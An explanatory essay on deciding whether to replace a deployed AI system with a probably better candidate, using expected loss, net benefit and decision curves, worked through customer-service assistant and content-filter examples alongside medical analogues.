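# Replacing a deployed AI system when the new one is only probably better: expected loss as a deployment criterion

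## The choice between a system in use and one that is probably better

In statistical decision theory, the expected loss of a choice is the amount by which it falls short of the best available option, averaged over everything the decision maker still considers possible. Medical statisticians use it when a new diagnostic test or risk model looks better than the one in use but the data are inconclusive. Organisations that run AI systems face the same situation whenever a newer system scores slightly higher in testing.

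Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their accounts. The model in use is the incumbent, and a newer model that might replace it is the candidate. The company's team tests each model on a separate random sample of 1,000 past questions and grades the answers. The incumbent gets 81% right and the candidate 83%, and a 95% confidence interval for the candidate's lead runs from about −1.4 to +5.4 points. The candidate is probably better, but it might be a little worse. The team can switch to the candidate, keep the incumbent and drop the candidate, or test further and decide later.

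Evaluators of language models often ignore uncertainty. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better. In a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for comparing all 36 pairs. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports a similar result for competition mathematics problems, using Bayesian methods. Some models ranked separately by their point estimates share a rank once their credible intervals (the ranges that hold the true score with 95% probability) are considered, because the intervals overlap. Even when a gap may be noise, someone still has to choose which model to deploy.

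### Switch, keep or test further

*The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) formalises all three actions and applies the framework to credit scoring. An organisation has a predictive model in production when new kinds of data become available, and it trains a second model to use them. At each review it switches to the new model, discards it for good, or continues to collect data. The reason for waiting differs somewhat from the company's. The new model in the paper trains on a small but growing dataset, so it tends to improve while the organisation waits. The company's candidate does not change during the wait, and the team only learns more about it.

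Much of the argument about uncertain evidence comes from overlooking the third action, further testing. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistician who must choose between two buses to catch a train. One bus gets to the station on time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference nowhere near statistical significance (p = 0.6). The statistician should take the bus with the better record, because waiting for more data would mean missing the train.

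A team that switches systems only after a statistically significant result will keep the incumbent after every inconclusive test. Outsiders then can't tell whether the team has found the incumbent better or doesn't know yet.

While the team runs more tests, some model still has to answer the customers. If it is the incumbent, the team loses whatever the candidate would have done better over those weeks, and also pays for the tests. The team could instead deploy the candidate now and keep testing it. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (Krebs, Bubela and colleagues, 2025) includes this option among four for drug regulators, who can approve a drug outright, approve it on condition that the maker collects more evidence, delay it for another trial, or refuse it. The health economist Karl Claxton had already argued in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) that choosing an option on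 present evidence and deciding whether to acquire more evidence are simultaneous but conceptually distinct decisions.

*Sequential Decisions*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, gives the basic theorem that when an experiment is free and might change the decision, waiting for the result is strictly better than deciding now. If no plausible result would change the team's mind, testing on another thousand questions has no value for this decision, however much it narrows the confidence interval.

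### Prior, posterior and expected loss

Before grading any answers, the team has some view of how much better or worse the candidate might be than the system in use. A prior expresses that view as a probability distribution. It might be narrow if the last ten upgrades all scored within a few points of their predecessors, or nearly flat if the team has little evidence. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test results to give the posterior distribution.

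The probability of superiority is the posterior probability that the candidate's net benefit exceeds the incumbent's. Net benefit is benefits minus harms, with an exchange rate that converts harms into the same unit as benefits. If the company counts only correct answers and starts from a flat prior, its test gives a probability of superiority of about 88%.

Expected loss takes account of how much better or worse the candidate might be. In each possible state of affairs, the loss is the amount by which the chosen option falls short of the best one, which is zero if the choice was right. The expected loss of the choice is the average of these losses, weighted by the posterior probability of each state.

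Suppose the posterior consists of five equally likely outcomes. The table gives two such posteriors, one narrow and one wide. Each outcome is the candidate's lead over the incumbent in points of net benefit.

| Outcome | Narrow case: candidate's lead | Loss if the team switches | Loss if it keeps the incumbent | Wide case: candidate's lead | Loss if the team switches | Loss if it keeps the incumbent |
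|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 0 | 4 | +9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | +3 | 0 | 3 | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | +3 | 0 | 3 | +7 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | 1 | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | +2 | 4 | 6 |

In both cases the candidate wins in four outcomes out of five, which gives it an 80% probability of superiority, and it leads by 2 points on average. But the expected loss of switching is 0.2 points in the narrow case and 4 points in the wide one. The wide case might describe a model that handles most questions better but may have a serious flaw that the test was too small to reveal. Further testing to find out which outcome is the true one would be worth considerable effort in the wide case but very little in the narrow one.

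If the −20 is changed to −40, the probability of superiority is still 80%, but the candidate's average lead falls to −2. Switching now has an expected loss of 8 points, compared with 6 for keeping the incumbent. A rule such as "switch when the candidate is at least 75% likely to be better" would still lead to a switch.

The two expected losses always differ by exactly the average lead (2.2 minus 0.2 in the narrow case, 6 minus 4 in the wide one), so the option with the smallest expected loss always has the highest average net benefit. Expected loss is therefore not needed to find which option is ahead on average, but it adds a measure of how much is at stake in being wrong.

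Krebs and colleagues work through a medical version of the table. Their hypothetical new drug has an average cure probability of 65% and the standard treatment 55%, each with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a cure is worth ten years of good health. They draw ten pairs of cure probabilities at random. The standard treatment is better in five of the ten, but the margins are larger when the drug is better. In one draw, the drug cures 91% of patients and the standard treatment 31%. Choosing the drug has an expected loss of 0.22 years per patient before discounting. The same calculation gives 1.22 years for staying with the standard treatment. Ten draws are too few for a real decision. Under the distributions they were drawn from, the probability that the drug is better is roughly 72%, compared with 50% in the draws.

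Real analyses use thousands of draws. In *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2023) used 10,000 to evaluate a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, with test data from 500 patients. The alternative to using the model was to give every patient the more aggressive treatment. The model had only a 75.9% probability of being the best strategy, but the expected loss of using it was 0.0005 in units of correctly treated patients, or half a patient per thousand decisions. Over the more than 800,000 heart attacks a year in the United States, that adds up to about 400 correctly treated patients a year. On the company's test of 1,000 questions per model, switching has an expected loss of about one correct answer per thousand questions, and keeping the incumbent about 21. How much these losses matter also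 depends on how many questions come in.

### Origins of the method

The approach goes back to Harvard Business School in the late 1950s. Howard Raiffa had taught hypothesis testing and confidence intervals at Columbia, but he had come to find them "not so much wrong but largely irrelevant for decisional purposes" (Raiffa, 2002, *Decision Analysis*). At Harvard he met Robert Schlaifer, a classicist by training who had taken over the statistics course when the school's only statistician retired. Schlaifer had taught himself from the field's classics and reached much the same conclusion. Their 1961 book, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, has chapters on "opportunity loss", the value of information and the selection of the best of several processes. The standard problem included further testing from the start. Raiffa taught it as a tree with four moves: choose an experiment, see its result,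 choose an act, and learn the truth.

Claxton applied this reasoning to the evaluation of health technologies in 1999. He called the rules of statistical inference arbitrary and argued that decisions should rest on average net benefit alone, whether or not a difference is statistically significant. He used the spread of the posterior distribution only to judge whether more information is worth acquiring.

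Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curves in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) to compare prediction models by their clinical consequences, using only the data from the models' own tests. Measures of accuracy did not show whether a model would help patients, and *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes full decision analyses as too unwieldy for regular use. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the level of risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to treat. By 2023 close to 2,000 papers a year mentioned the method in their abstracts.

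Most of those papers gave only point estimates. Laure Wynants and colleagues had proposed a Bayesian version in 2018 for pooling data from several hospitals. In 2023, Sadatsafavi and colleagues worked out the expected loss for a single validation study. The same year, in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, Cruz and Korthauer released software that computes full posteriors for net benefit, usually in under a second for yes-or-no outcomes.

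### What the method would need in order to work for AI

Cruz and Korthauer also compared ADNEX, a model that estimates a patient's risk of ovarian cancer, with a hypothetical diagnostic test already in use. Using data from 2,403 patients, they found a 74% probability that ADNEX was better if doctors treated patients as high-risk above a predicted probability of 41%. A hospital that switched would therefore have a 26% probability of replacing its standard of care with something worse, a "potentially irrecoverable" loss. They suggest that a risk-averse hospital might refuse to change until it had more data. The journal version, *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2024), adds that holding back also does harm if the new strategy is better.

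Vickers and colleagues, like Claxton before them, reject the cautious reading. In their view, uncertainty can justify more research but should never change today's choice. *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis* proposes a compromise, a rule that subtracts the expected loss of recommending each treatment from its expected value. An AI team has to decide whether to replace its current system with one that is only probably better, and whether expected loss is the right criterion for that decision.

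All of this work is about medicine. The method carries over to AI systems only if the good and bad effects of both systems can be measured on one scale, which is sometimes possible. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) compares language models in dollars on 150 management tasks from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from paid freelance software work. It adds the cost of each attempt to the payout at stake when the model fails. The best single model has a total cost of $71,625, and the missing information about model quality is worth roughly $35,000. The company in the example has no such prices, so it would have to decide how many correct answers make up for one customer's account details going to a stranger.

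The posterior also has to be credible. The 88% in the company's case assumes that next year's questions will resemble last year's and that the graders mark them correctly. When a simulator or an automatic grader is used instead of real outcomes, its errors also affect the result, and a good record of agreement with real outcomes does not show how much those errors matter. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examines a comparison of six robot-control policies in which choosing by simulated score gave the best result when all six were available. For the worst-case subset of those policies, the same simulator led to a choice 36 points worse than the best one available.

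Finally, the calculation has to include the costs of switching. Cruz and Korthauer point out that hospitals cannot keep reversing changes to infrastructure, staff habits and regulatory approvals. Going back also does not help a patient who has already been harmed. Digalakis and colleagues include a one-time cost for the switch. Suppose that this cost, spread over the candidate's time in use, is 2 points in the table. The average lead then falls to zero in both cases, but the probability that switching is worthwhile drops from 80% to 60% in the narrow case and stays at 80% in the wide case.

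## Putting benefits, harms and costs on one scale

Medical statisticians usually derive the exchange rate between benefits and harms from a threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor and patient would choose to act. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, use the example of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. A biopsy can find an aggressive tumour early, but it is unpleasant and sometimes causes an infection. If a urologist would carry out at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, the urologist's threshold is 10%, and finding one such cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies.

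### From a threshold to an exchange rate

Let t be the threshold, B the benefit of acting when the disease is present and H the harm of acting when it is absent. For a patient whose risk is exactly t, acting and not acting are equally good, so the expected benefit, t × B, equals the expected harm, (1 − t) × H, and H/B = t/(1 − t). The harm of an unnecessary biopsy is therefore 1/9 of the benefit of finding a cancer if the threshold is 10%, and 1/19 if it is 5%. The calculation uses only this ratio, so nobody has to put a value on a cancer or a biopsy separately.

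For a test on n people,

net benefit = (TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / n

where TP is the number of true positives (people with the disease whom the test flags) and FP the number of false positives (people without it whom the test flags). The unit is true positives per person tested.

In the urologist's case, 25 of 100 men have an aggressive cancer. A new marker flags 72 men, 22 of whom have an aggressive cancer. Biopsying all 100 men gives a net benefit of (25 − 75/9)/100, or 0.167. Biopsying only the flagged men gives (22 − 50/9)/100, or 0.164. The marker spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but misses three cancers, so at this exchange rate biopsying everyone is slightly better. At a threshold of 20%, an unnecessary biopsy counts as a quarter of a cancer found, and using the marker has the higher net benefit, 0.095 compared with 0.063.

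Biopsy for everyone is an example of the default strategy "treat all". The other default, "treat none", always has a net benefit of zero. A new test can beat an old one and still be worse than one of these defaults. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives a simple check for each. A test beats "treat none" if the share of flagged people who have the disease is above the threshold, and it beats "treat all" if the share of unflagged people who have the disease is below the threshold. Of the 28 men the marker leaves unflagged, three (10.7%) have cancer, so the marker beats biopsy for everyone only at thresholds above 10.7%. In *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026), a machine-learning model for detecting a heart-valve defect on ultrasound scans does slightly worse than "treat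 all" at thresholds below about 23%.

A decision curve plots the net benefit of every strategy, including the defaults, over a range of thresholds. The analyst should settle the range first. Vickers and colleagues quote a urologist who would never do a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and who can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. The threshold expresses what patients and doctors care about, and a model's test results contain no information about that. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* warns against choosing the threshold by looking for the best point on the curve, but the mistake still turns up in new work. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) reports an "optimum" at a threshold of about 0.5 and infers that the model helps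 most there.

### Two content filters

The method also applies directly to an AI system that makes a single yes-or-no decision. Suppose a platform filters messages, 2% of which are harmful. The incumbent catches 80% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 3% of the harmless ones. The candidate catches 85% and wrongly blocks 4%. Out of 10,000 messages, the incumbent stops 160 of the 200 harmful ones and blocks 294 harmless ones, while the candidate stops 170 and blocks 392. Switching would stop ten more harmful messages and block 98 more harmless ones.

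The platform's threshold is the lowest probability of harm at which it would want to block a message. Blocking nothing has a net benefit of zero at every threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms worth one catch | Incumbent | Candidate | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.0154 | 0.0162 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0145 | 0.0149 | −0.0316 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0127 | 0.0126 | −0.0889 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0087 | 0.0072 | −0.2250 |

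The curves cross where 98 false alarms are worth exactly ten catches, at a threshold of about 9.3%. Below it the platform should prefer the candidate, and above it the incumbent. (These figures treat the error rates as known. With a posterior for each rate, net benefit has a posterior too.)

Accuracy would have been a poor guide here. The incumbent handles 96.7% of messages correctly and the candidate 95.8%, but a filter that blocks nothing gets 98% right. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy amounts to net benefit at a threshold of 50%, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Few platforms would insist on being 50% sure a message was dangerous before blocking it. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, accuracy was the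 most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers, used in more than half of the relevant papers.

The right threshold also depends on how much good a block does. Suppose the platform's managers chose 5% assuming that blocked messages never arrive, then learn that half the senders reword theirs and get them through. A catch now does half as much good, so a false alarm counts for 2/19 of a catch instead of 1/19. The threshold rises to 9.5%, which puts the incumbent just ahead.

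The share of messages that are harmful also matters. If it were 4% instead of 2%, with the same error rates, the curves would cross at about 17%. Net benefit figures from different platforms are hard to compare because even a perfect filter would score only 0.02 where 2% of messages are harmful and 0.04 where 4% are. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls this property unintuitive.

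Many filters give each message a probability of being harmful and leave the cutoff to the user. With such filters, the team should set both to block at the platform's own threshold before comparing them. Otherwise it may just be comparing two vendors' default settings. This works only if the probabilities are roughly right. A filter that ranks messages well but assigns a 4% probability when the true risk is 40% will let through messages the platform would want to stop.

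The managers may agree only that the threshold lies between 5% and 10%, and the curves cross inside that range. The platform probably needs one filter for everybody, whereas a doctor could use a new test for some patients and not for others. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the loss from errors over the disputed range, with equal weight on each threshold. The candidate has the lower average loss from 5% to 10%, but the incumbent does if the range runs from 5% to 20%. The managers therefore still have to agree on a range, though not on a single threshold.

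The range of thresholds can also determine which model ranks best in real data. Guidelines differ on how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before she takes a preventive drug, with proposed thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models on this problem. The model they had tuned to a 2% threshold ranked last when they averaged over all possible thresholds, but first when they averaged over the disputed range.

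### The cost of using the test

A test can be costly or harmful. Decision curve analysis accounts for this by subtracting a term called test harm from the net benefit. Analysts set test harm to one divided by the maximum number of tests a doctor would be willing to do to find one case if the test were perfect. If a doctor would order at most 30 MRI scans to find one aggressive prostate cancer, the test harm is 1/30, or about 0.033.

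Accounting for the harm of a test can change which strategy is best. In a worked example by Vickers and colleagues, measuring a blood marker in every patient looks best at thresholds from 5% to 24%. After they subtract a harm of 1/30 for each patient measured, measuring the marker only in patients at intermediate risk is better at any threshold above 8%. The selective strategy incurs the harm only for patients who have the test.

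Suppose the candidate filter uses more computing power than the incumbent, and the platform would pay for the extra computing on up to 5,000 messages to stop one harmful message. The test harm is then 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Subtracting it reduces the candidate's lead at a threshold of 5% from about 0.0005 to 0.0003, and the curves cross at 7.5% instead of 9.3%. If the platform would pay for the extra computing on only 2,000 messages, the test harm is 0.0005 and the lead at 5% disappears.

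Cruz and Korthauer point out that such costs are subjective and depend on local resources, so a test's developers may be unable to work them out for everyone who might use it. For AI systems, the running cost is often easy to find because providers publish prices. The one-off cost of switching needs to be treated separately because it depends on how long the new system stays in use.

### Assistants that have no single threshold

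A threshold that suits one of a general-purpose assistant's tasks may be quite wrong for another. When the assistant is unsure, a customer asking about opening hours will still want its best guess, but one asking whether a large payment has cleared would rather hear that it doesn't know.

Part of the method still works if the assistant can decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes that a test should tell the model the confidence level, t, it needs before answering. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. Decision curves use the same formula to penalize false positives. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

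The penalty can reverse the comparison between the company's two models. Suppose the incumbent answers 81% of customers' questions correctly, gets 14% wrong and declines 5%, while the candidate gets 83% right and 16% wrong and declines 1%. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point and both models score 67 per hundred questions. At 75%, a wrong answer loses three points and the incumbent scores higher, 39 to 35.

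Some models could do better if the prompt stated the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training models to answer or abstain according to a target in the prompt. It also mentions an earlier attempt in which the model did not learn to behave differently for different targets. A team that plans to state a threshold in its prompts should include it when testing both models.

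Kalai and colleagues would like the penalty for an error to reflect the real harm it causes, but they consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. A single company deciding whether to replace its system has less difficulty, because it knows its application and its users.

#### Severity weights

Errors also differ in severity, but an ordinary benchmark would count a fabricated court ruling and a wrong date as one error each. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 questions for severity on a scale from 0 to 4. Models with the same error rate often differed in how many of their errors were severe, and the error rate left about 65% of the variation in Wang's severity index unexplained.

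*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 test questions its own penalty, L, for a wrong answer. To set the penalties, language models compare four questions at a time and pick the ones where a failure would do the most and the least damage. A statistical model then converts these choices into a value of L for each question. A wrong answer loses L points, a correct answer gains one, and an unnecessary refusal loses two. A refusal gains one point if the question rests on a false premise or leaves out something essential. Under this scoring, a model should answer an ordinary question when its chance of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L), where C is the penalty for an unnecessary refusal. If L is 9, the model needs to be 90% sure when refusing carries no penalty, but only 70% sure when refusing loses two points.

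Lei and colleagues tested 20 models this way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 62% of the questions that should be refused, while GPT-5 refused 80%. GPT-5's overall utility score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was slightly higher (0.735 compared with 0.730). Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 0.823, although its accuracy was only 62%.

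These rankings may not hold for a particular company. Half of the benchmark's questions call for a refusal, a far higher share than most assistants would meet in use, and this favours cautious models. The ranking also changed substantially when the penalty for an unnecessary refusal was 16 points or more, though it hardly changed between 0.5 and 4 points. A company whose staff must handle every refused question might well need a penalty at the high end.

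A language model can set the weights, as it did for Lei and colleagues. They checked the result against 25 people who judged 1,500 of the questions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.71. That is good enough for comparing models across thousands of questions, but any single weight could be far off. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people rated errors about colour some 20 points away from the baseline type of error, while GPT-4o's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. The weight may also depend on who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood of harm separately for each user, so advice to take on a large debt gets the worst rating if the user has no income.

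A company with a few serious kinds of failure can set the weights itself. Suppose its team sorts the two assistants' answers as follows, per 10,000 questions.

| Result | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 8,100 | 8,300 |
| Declined to answer | 500 | 100 |
| Minor error | 1,099 | 1,347 |
| Wrong amount of money | 300 | 250 |
| Another customer's details disclosed | 1 | 3 |

The team counts a correct answer as 1 and doesn't penalize a refusal or a minor error, because the customer just asks again. Its members agree that a wrong amount cancels between four and ten correct answers, but they disagree about how many a disclosure cancels. If a wrong amount cancels four, the candidate is 400 points ahead before counting disclosures. The candidate makes two more disclosures than the current system, so the two systems break even if each disclosure cancels 200 correct answers.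 If a wrong amount cancels ten, the break-even point is 350.

The team can plot the candidate's lead against the weight on a disclosure, much like a decision curve. The managers don't have to agree on the exact weight. If they all think a disclosure is worse than 350 correct answers, they should keep the incumbent, however bad they think wrong amounts are. If they all put it below 200 correct answers, they should switch. Further argument about the weights is useful only if some managers fall between 200 and 350, or if some are above that range and others below it.

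#### Money and time

Money is the simpler unit when most of the consequences are financial, as in the comparison on paid freelance software tasks. Staff time can also be the unit. If a correct answer saves six minutes of staff time and a wrong one takes 30 minutes to fix, a wrong answer cancels the savings from five correct ones. With the rates above, the incumbent would save 66 minutes per hundred questions and the candidate only 18. This calculation treats all errors alike, so it would be a bad choice for a company whose candidate adds mostly minor errors.

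In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) add the cost of running a model to the prices assigned to each error, each refusal and each second of delay. They compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with three ordinary models on difficult mathematics questions. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. If delay cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice on average once an error cost more than $0.20. With delay priced at $10 a minute, an error had to cost about $100 before the reasoning models were worth using.

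Zellinger and Thomson recommend that organisations typically use the most powerful model available, because errors are likely to cost far more than running the model. They had in mind queries that cost one to ten cents, but long tasks for current models can cost far more. In *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task to run on its index of benchmarks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower and cost $0.72. If one point on the index meant one more failed task in a hundred, a team that switched from Astra to Sol would save $254 per hundred tasks and have one more failure. It should switch if that failure costs it less than $254.

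The team would no longer have faced this trade-off seven weeks later. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A candidate like that can be worth adopting even if it does the work no better. But two models with the same overall score can make different mistakes, so the company would still need to know how often the cheaper one discloses customers' details. If the saving is 50 cents a task and a disclosure costs $100,000, one extra disclosure in 200,000 tasks cancels the saving.

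### Harms to people who do not benefit

The men who risk an unnecessary biopsy are also the men who might have a cancer found, so each can judge whether the exchange is good for him before he knows which group he is in. This is often impossible with AI systems because the harms and benefits fall on different people. The filter protects recipients, but its false alarms burden senders. An assistant might disclose the details of a former customer who has never used it and gains nothing from its better answers.

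Net benefit is a total, so it doesn't depend on how the harms are distributed. If nearly all of the candidate filter's 98 extra false alarms hit messages in one minority language, its net benefit curve would be the same. To detect this, the platform would have to calculate net benefit separately for speakers of that language. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms of language models, measures different dimensions of harm separately and also examines the worst cases, on the grounds that worst cases drive social harm more than average behaviour does.

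The exchange rate between errors and money also depends on who sets it. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as the sum of money that would leave the organisation using the model indifferent between the error and the cash. For medical diagnosis, they derive a figure of $333 from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and an estimate that roughly one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. The calculation leaves out the patients harmed by the other 1,499 errors. The figure may be a fair estimate of what an error costs a hospital, but it reflects very little of the harm to patients. An organisation that used it to choose between two diagnostic systems would be accepting harm to its patients to save itself money.

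It would be better to ask the people who bear the harm, or their representatives, to set the weight. They may disagree. Flores and colleagues note that prostate patients may value survival equally and still disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are to live with. A range of weights can express this disagreement but can't settle whose answer should count.

### Harms that should not be traded

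Some people object to having any exchange rate between benefits and harms. They may feel that no number of convenient answers makes up for exposing someone's private details, or that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however many crimes it prevents. Flores and colleagues mention criminal sentencing as a case where accuracy counts wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which conflicts with most legal and ethical traditions. A different exchange rate would answer their complaint, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks such harms can't be compared with benefits at all.

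The usual reply is that choosing a system implies an exchange rate between misses and false alarms anyway. Blocking every message would stop the 40 harmful ones that the incumbent filter misses, but it would cause 9,506 more false alarms. A platform that declines to do this treats a missed harmful message as less bad than about 238 blocked harmless ones. If no number of false alarms could outweigh a single miss, the platform would have to block every message, which would shut down its messaging service.

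This reply is a strong objection to the idea that a harm has infinite weight. An infinite weight would also let the smallest difference in the risk of that harm decide which system ranks higher. If disclosing a patient's records had infinite weight, a medical assistant that saved thousands of lives would rank below one that saved none, even if the first assistant's chance of disclosure were only one in a billion higher.

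The objection can also be made without infinite weights. Many people think that harming someone is worse than failing to prevent a harm, and an assistant that gives away a customer's details does the harm itself. Others would say that the customer has a right to privacy that the company may not give up on her behalf, even for a large benefit. The 238 false alarms do not refute either view. They show what the platform's choice implies if it was weighing consequences, but the people who raise the objection deny that this is the right way to choose.

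The disagreement often doesn't affect a replacement decision. If the candidate is better on ordinary questions and no worse on disclosures, both sides can accept it. If it is worse on disclosures, as in the table, the team can leave disclosures out of the total and report them on a separate line with the break-even weight of 200 to 350 correct answers. Managers who accept an exchange rate can then apply their own, and those who don't can set a hard limit on the harm.

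## From test results to the expected loss of each choice

A net benefit calculated from test results is an estimate, because a different sample of patients or messages would have given a different figure. To find the expected loss of each choice, an analyst first needs a posterior distribution for the candidate's lead over the incumbent. Most of the work and most of the opportunities for mistakes are in this step.

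### From counts to a posterior

The net benefit of a yes-or-no test at a threshold t depends on three unknown rates. Cruz and Korthauer write it in terms of the prevalence p (the share of people who have the disease), the sensitivity Se (the share of those people whom the test flags) and the specificity Sp (the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged):

net benefit = Se × p − (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

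Their software, bayesDCA, gives each rate a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) covers the values from 0 to 1, has its mean at a/(a + b), and becomes narrower as a and b grow. The default prior is Beta(1, 1), which is flat. The software updates it by adding the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b.

Suppose the message-filtering platform runs its incumbent filter on a sample of 10,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. The filter catches 160 of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 294 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The posterior is Beta(201, 9,801) for the prevalence, Beta(161, 41) for the sensitivity and Beta(9,507, 295) for the specificity. The three distributions are independent, because only the harmful messages carry information about sensitivity and only the harmless ones about specificity. The software can therefore draw a value from each, put the three values into the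 formula and record the net benefit, which it does 4,000 times by default. For the incumbent filter at a threshold of 5%, about 95% of the net benefit values would fall between 0.012 and 0.017.

A second strategy gets its own sensitivity and specificity but uses the same prevalence in each draw. For example, Cruz and Korthauer compared ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, with its main rival at a threshold of 6%, which is to treat every patient as high-risk. The 95% intervals for the two net benefits overlap. The interval for treating everyone is about 0.04 wide because the prevalence is estimated from only 2,403 patients. But an error in the prevalence moves both net benefits in the same direction, and the two posteriors have a correlation of 0.98. When Cruz and Korthauer subtracted one net benefit from the other within each draw, most of the uncertainty cancelled out. ADNEX's net benefit was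 higher by 0.014, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.018, and its probability of being better was over 99.9%.

bayesDCA uses the same prevalence for two strategies but draws their sensitivities and specificities as if each strategy had been tested on different people. If a platform runs two filters on the same messages, this discards information, because both filters probably catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones.

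### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

The company with the customer-service models tested them on separate samples. Suppose it now gives both models the same 1,000 questions, and the incumbent again answers 81% correctly and the candidate 83%. Both models answer 700 questions correctly, and both fail on 60. Only the candidate is right on 130, and only the incumbent on the remaining 110.

The candidate's lead is (130 − 110)/1,000, or 2.0 points, as before. Its standard error now depends on how often the models disagree:

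standard error = √(130 + 110 − (130 − 110)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 1.55 points

With separate samples, the standard error of the lead was 1.72 points. If the prior is flat, the posterior for the lead is approximately normal, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.55, so the probability that the new system is better is about 90%.

The team can also calculate this probability without the normal approximation, by putting a flat prior on the shares of the four kinds of outcome. The probability of superiority is then the probability that a draw from Beta(131, 111) exceeds one half, which is again about 90%. The first parameter is one more than the number of questions that only the new model got right, and the second is one more than the number that only the old model got right. The other 760 questions don't affect this probability, but they do affect the estimate of how much better the new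 model is.

Pairing helps only a little here because the two models often get different questions wrong. If the candidate were a light update of the incumbent, they might disagree on just 60 questions, with the candidate right on 40 and the incumbent right on 20. The candidate's lead would still be 2.0 points, but the standard error would be 0.77 points and the probability of superiority would be 99.5%.

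The separate confidence intervals would be the same in both cases, 78.6% to 83.4% for the incumbent and 80.7% to 85.3% for the candidate. They overlap heavily, and they don't show whether the candidate's lead is doubtful or almost certain.

Evaluators of language models still test for differences by checking whether intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* allows evaluators to claim that two models differ only if their credible intervals don't overlap. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the same criterion. It classifies two models as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other, and the result as inconclusive if the intervals overlap only in part.

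Even for separate samples, the criterion for a difference is stricter than the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. If two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006. The criterion for equivalence is worse. Suppose one model gets 80% on 100 questions and another gets 84% on 10,000. The second model's interval fits inside the first one's, so they would count as equivalent under the rule, even though the second model could be anything from 4 points worse to 12 points better.

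Calculating the difference directly is better, using paired results if possible. AI teams can nearly always give two systems the same tasks, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes unpaired comparisons as uncommon in AI evaluation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend a Bayesian model that allows for correlation between the two systems' results, because it gives narrower intervals. They consider an unpaired Bayesian analysis a reasonable fallback when the paired one is too much trouble.

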